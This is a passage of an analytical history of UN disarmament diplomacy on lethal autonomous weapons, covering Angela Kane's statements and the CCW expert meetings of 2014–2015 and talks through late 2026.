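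Progress since then has been slow. After the informal meetings of Kane's time, a review conference in December 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts, to meet for ten days in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The parties did not tell the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" until 2023, and then only "without prejudging its nature," so the result could be a treaty or a non-binding document. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

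Meanwhile, the General Assembly also held informal consultations on the subject in New York in May 2025. They were open to every UN member, which was close to what Kane had wanted in 2014, but had no mandate to draft a treaty. Another sign of how many governments wanted rules came the next year, when Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on 29 October.

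The CCW's experts adopted a report on their 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The parties then had to decide the next step at a review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

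Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But on 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's old post, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

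After 13 years, the pessimistic view of the CCW talks seems fairer, but a different forum would not necessarily have done better. Governments that wanted a treaty could have negotiated one without Russia and the United States, and a majority in the General Assembly could have adopted it. They would probably have a text by now, but Russia and the United States would not have been obliged to join.

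## What did she and her office say around the expert meetings of 2014 and 2015?

Kane did not speak at the first expert meeting, in May 2014, and sent only a short video message to the second, in April 2015. She made her strongest statement in a newspaper interview in August 2014, when she said that, in her own opinion, autonomous weapons should be outlawed. In her official speeches, she asked governments to consider new rules but left open whether these should include a ban. Her office mostly helped to run the meetings and said little about what their outcome should be.

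### Her case for acting early

On 5 March 2014, ten weeks before the first expert meeting in May, Kane addressed the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. According to Stop Killer Robots, she said that history had shown "we do not need to wait for a threat to emerge fully" before acting, and that "the mere existence of an international legal obligation is often not enough" to restrain a technology. British Pugwash's *The ethics of developing technologies* dates the second remark to July 2014. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the campaign reported the remark in a post that refers to the May meeting as upcoming.

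Kane's second point is relevant to Britain's argument that existing law was sufficient. A specific prohibition, like the one on blinding lasers, is harder to dispute than a general duty not to attack civilians, which leaves each army to judge whether its own weapons can comply. But a ban on autonomous weapons would also be a legal obligation, so by Kane's reasoning it might not be enough either.

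A month later, in Auckland, Kane listed five standards for a disarmament treaty, including a means of checking that states comply. Compliance would be difficult to check for autonomous weapons, because a drone that needs its operator's permission to fire could stop needing it after a software change. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the second expert meeting that it should be possible to tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it allowed for human control. He may be right, but armies would have to let foreign inspectors read the code, and could change it after the inspectors left.

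Kane's longest official statement on the subject was a lecture in Christchurch on 9 April 2014. She listed autonomous weapons among many emerging technologies, including cyberweapons and genetically engineered bioweapons, that she believed would require new controls, "some political, some legal." She thought existing humanitarian law "fairly robust" and pointed to Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. She said governments and campaigners were trying to ensure that states either prohibited the development of autonomous weapons or allowed it under rules that could be monitored and that preserved accountability.

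Kane did not choose between these outcomes in Christchurch, and in April 2014 she was not publicly asking for a ban on autonomous weapons. Speaking to New Zealand's parliamentarians earlier in the trip, she had called for a ban on weapons in space but only for considering "norms for regulating" drones, autonomous weapons and cyberweapons. The wording was probably deliberate, because in Auckland she had insisted on the difference between eliminating a weapon and regulating it.

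### The meeting of May 2014

Simon-Michel of France chaired the first expert meeting. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2014) counted 87 countries attending, which UNODA's support unit called a record for such a meeting.

Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, spoke for the United Nations. He held the same rank as Kane and was bolder than she had been in New Zealand. In his opening remarks, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Møller (2014) urged delegates to take "bold action" and keep the decision to end a life under human control. He said the ban on blinding lasers was "an example to be followed again." He did not use the word "ban" for autonomous weapons, but following that example would seem to mean banning them, and Wareham reports that he called for a ban in a later article. He also told delegates that there could be "no better forum" than the CCW, whereas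 Kane said the following month that she would have gone to the General Assembly first.

UNODA staff attended, but Wareham's detailed account mentions no statement by Kane or her office. UNODA lists the UN speech under the Geneva office, which is consistent with Møller having spoken alone for the Secretariat. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also spoke. According to Boulanin and Grip's *Humanitarian arms control*, UNIDIR asked governments to focus on the functions that worried people, such as selecting a target and deciding to use force, rather than on how advanced the technology was. This suggestion was useful because an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself raises few of these worries if a person still chooses what it attacks.

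Experts opened each session with talks on the technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether anyone should build such weapons. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and thought robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. He considered a ban premature but supported a moratorium until governments could agree on definitions and find out whether the weapons could comply with the law.

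Governments agreed that international humanitarian law applied to the weapons and that the discussion was at an early stage. Many also supported "meaningful human control," the idea that people should keep real control over selecting targets and deciding to attack. Simon-Michel reported that many speakers thought the idea "could be useful to address the question of autonomy," as quoted in Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014). He also listed a pre-emptive ban as one possible way forward. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for a ban.

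They disagreed on almost all the specifics. France and the United States thought it too early to define the weapons, while Austria and Germany wanted a definition. Austria, Germany and Sweden found it unacceptable to let a machine decide to kill. The Czech Republic thought that machines that fought better than people could reduce deaths. Matthew Waxman, an American law professor who addressed the meeting, told the Arms Control Association that many states saw existing law as a robust framework for new weapons. But Heyns, who also spoke, thought new legal concepts would be necessary.

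Austria proposed that states temporarily freeze the testing and development of autonomous weapons. Spain objected that nobody had defined what the freeze would cover. France argued that it would hamper civilian research, which used the same underlying technology. France had a point about development, even though governments could presumably exempt civilian research. Software that helps a delivery van navigate may also help a weapon navigate, and an outsider could not easily tell which use an engineer had in mind.

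In November 2014 the CCW parties agreed to hold a second meeting, lasting five days, although Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing." Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* (2014) shows that Kane's office again spoke on someone else's behalf, with her deputy, Virginia Gamba, reading out a message from Ban Ki-moon.

### "I think it should be outlawed"

By then Kane had gone much further, favouring a pre-emptive ban in an interview published on 27 August 2014 by the Telegraph, a British newspaper. Farmer (2014), in *Killer robots a small step away and must be outlawed*, quoted her as saying that launching a weapon without human intervention "dehumanises" war and makes it "faceless." She also asked who would be responsible and liable, as she had in 2013. She said many developing countries were worried that other states would use such weapons on their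 territory, as had happened with drones.

In 2013 Kane had not taken up Heyns' argument that killing by machine might be wrong in itself, but her new objection to a "faceless war" came close to it. She did not develop the thought, and a critic could say that a pilot who bombs a town from high altitude does not see any faces either.

Kane also spoke loosely in the interview, saying she did not believe there should be "a weapon, ever, that is not guided." Taken literally, this would rule out ordinary artillery shells, which are unguided. Elsewhere in the interview she said more precisely that the concern was about weapons that could both select and attack targets without human intervention. That description might still cover missile defences such as Aegis and Patriot, and Kane did not say whether she would exempt them.

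Kane made it fairly clear that she was speaking for herself, using the words "to my mind" and "I personally believe." She said the decision was "really in the hands of the states" able to develop the weapons. Ban had been more cautious in March, when he told the Advisory Board that the matter should "possibly" be addressed through "disarmament action."

When a senior official gives a personal opinion on her own subject, people almost always take it as the UN's, and the Telegraph's headline attributed Kane's view to a "top UN official." UNRCPD, UNODA's regional centre for Asia and the Pacific, publicised the article under her official title and did not mention that the view was personal. The centre evidently did not find her remarks embarrassing, but its publicity does not make the ban UNODA policy.

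### Was it only a small step?

Kane thought it was "only just a small step" from the self-driving cars that companies were testing on roads to weapons that no human would need to activate. The Telegraph reported that killer robots were "just a 'small step' from the battlefield," but Kane was describing how close the technology was and did not claim that any army was about to deploy it.

The same article cited a less worried expert, Huw Williams, an editor at a defence magazine. TimesLIVE's *Killer robots ready to suit up* gives a fuller version of his remarks. He said he was not aware of anyone working on killer robots at the time. Even the most advanced machines had little autonomy, he said. An operator gave them a task and waypoints, and they worked out the most efficient route. He accepted that a robot could in theory fire when its sensors detected something, but he thought commanders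 would dislike losing control of the battlefield and would struggle with accountability if the machine made a mistake.

Kane and Williams could both have been right, since engineers may be close to being able to build a weapon that nobody has ordered. But Kane's comparison with cars was weak. A self-driving car has to detect people in order to avoid them, but an autonomous weapon that attacked people would also have to tell soldiers from civilians, which is a much harder problem. Simpler autonomous weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, already existed.

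Kane was more cautious after she left the UN. In November 2016, she complained in *The Debate Around Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kane, 2016) that discussions of artificial intelligence too often dwelt on the "sensationalist threat" of killer robots. "We do not yet have killer robots," she wrote, although she acknowledged that progress was being made. Williams had the stronger argument in 2014 about the weapons that most worried the public, but this does not undermine Kane's case for a pre-emptive ban, which depended on acting before the weapons existed.

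### The meeting of April 2015

Ban announced on 24 March 2015 that Kane would step down, but she was still in office when the second expert meeting opened on 13 April. UNODA lists her video message to the meeting under that date. When she spoke at a meeting on the Arms Trade Treaty a week later, UNODA still called her High Representative (*High Representative Kane addresses Informal Meeting for the First Conference*, 2015).

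According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), Kane said in the message that the issue had moved in two years from "the realm of science-fiction to a serious international concern." She suggested that governments examine how existing weapons used autonomous technology, and how much human supervision would keep the use of autonomous weapons within humanitarian law. She also credited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with a "critical role" in drawing attention to the subject.

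In asking about supervision, Kane assumed that some uses of autonomous weapons might be lawful, whereas eight months earlier she had said they should be outlawed. Wareham summarised the message for the campaign without mentioning a call for a ban, and she would hardly have left one out. Kane had probably not changed her mind, but she was now addressing governments in her official capacity, and several opposed a ban.

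UNODA also kept to uncontroversial topics. On 15 April it held a side event with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy on legal reviews of new weapons, according to UNODA's programme. Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States recommended such reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons. The campaign thought these reviews were not nearly enough. Each government reviews its own weapons, so it may well approve one that other governments would consider unlawful.

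The German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired the meeting. Wareham counted 90 countries there, while Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counted 88. Participants discussed technology, the weapons' characteristics and humanitarian law, and spent a day on ethics, human rights and international security. Writing in his personal capacity, Biontino summarised the discussions in a 27-page report.

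Morley found wide agreement that governments should control the weapons, but no agreement on how. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine supported a ban for the first time. Israel asked others to keep "an open mind" about possible benefits. Only Israel and the United States said explicitly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons. China found the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" worrying. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire such weapons, but none of them would support a ban. They may have wanted to keep the option in case a rival built the weapons, or feared that a broad definition would cover systems they already owned.

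Meaningful human control was again the most popular idea. Human Rights Watch told the meeting that nearly two-thirds of the governments speaking that morning had mentioned the need for it. The organisation argued that anyone who requires such control is already banning fully autonomous weapons and should say so. This is true only if control means that a person approves each attack. A government might think it had enough control if it tested a weapon thoroughly and confined it to a small area for an hour, in which case the weapon could still legally choose its own targets. France objected that the phrase was "too vague," but its vagueness was probably one reason so many governments could support it.

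### Women among the experts, and UNIDIR's research

All 18 experts who gave presentations in May 2014 were men. Campaigners raised this with Kane in Maputo that June and again in New York in October, asking for more women in the CCW talks and in UN disarmament meetings generally. In April 2015, ten of the 30 experts were women, including Maya Brehm, who had briefed the Advisory Board in 2013, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch.

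In a letter to Kane on 30 March, Wareham (2015) thanked her for her support on the matter but did not say what Kane had done. Biontino presumably made the final decision on the speakers, and campaigners may have lobbied him too. Still, this was a more practical matter than a ban, and a High Representative could help by speaking to the chairman.

UNIDIR contributed research on the "weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" and held a side event on transparency during the second meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists Jarmo Sareva as UNIDIR's speaker in the general debate. He had read out Kane's statement to the Human Rights Council in 2013, when he worked for her, but UNIDIR is separate from her office and its research was not a statement of her views.

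### How a ban became the UN's position

Later UN officials could state officially a view that Kane had expressed only as her own. António Guterres, who followed Ban as Secretary-General in 2017, told the CCW's expert group in March 2019 that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "morally repugnant and should be prohibited by international law" (United Nations, *Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2019). In May 2025 he repeated his call for a binding agreement by 2026 (*Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*).

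The same year, Izumi Nakamitsu, now High Representative, said that international law should ban machines with "fully delegated power" to take human life. "That's the United Nations position," she added, in UN Geneva's *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*. Kane held the same post in 2014 and wanted much the same thing, but she could not have called it the United Nations position then.

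On 25 August 2026 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint appeal they had first made in 2023. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. The appeal asked for both bans and restrictions but stopped short of a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). This official position fits Nakamitsu's statement if the ban applies to machines that decide to kill people and the restrictions to other autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could leave a ship's missile defences legal, which Kane's wording in the Telegraph would not clearly have done.
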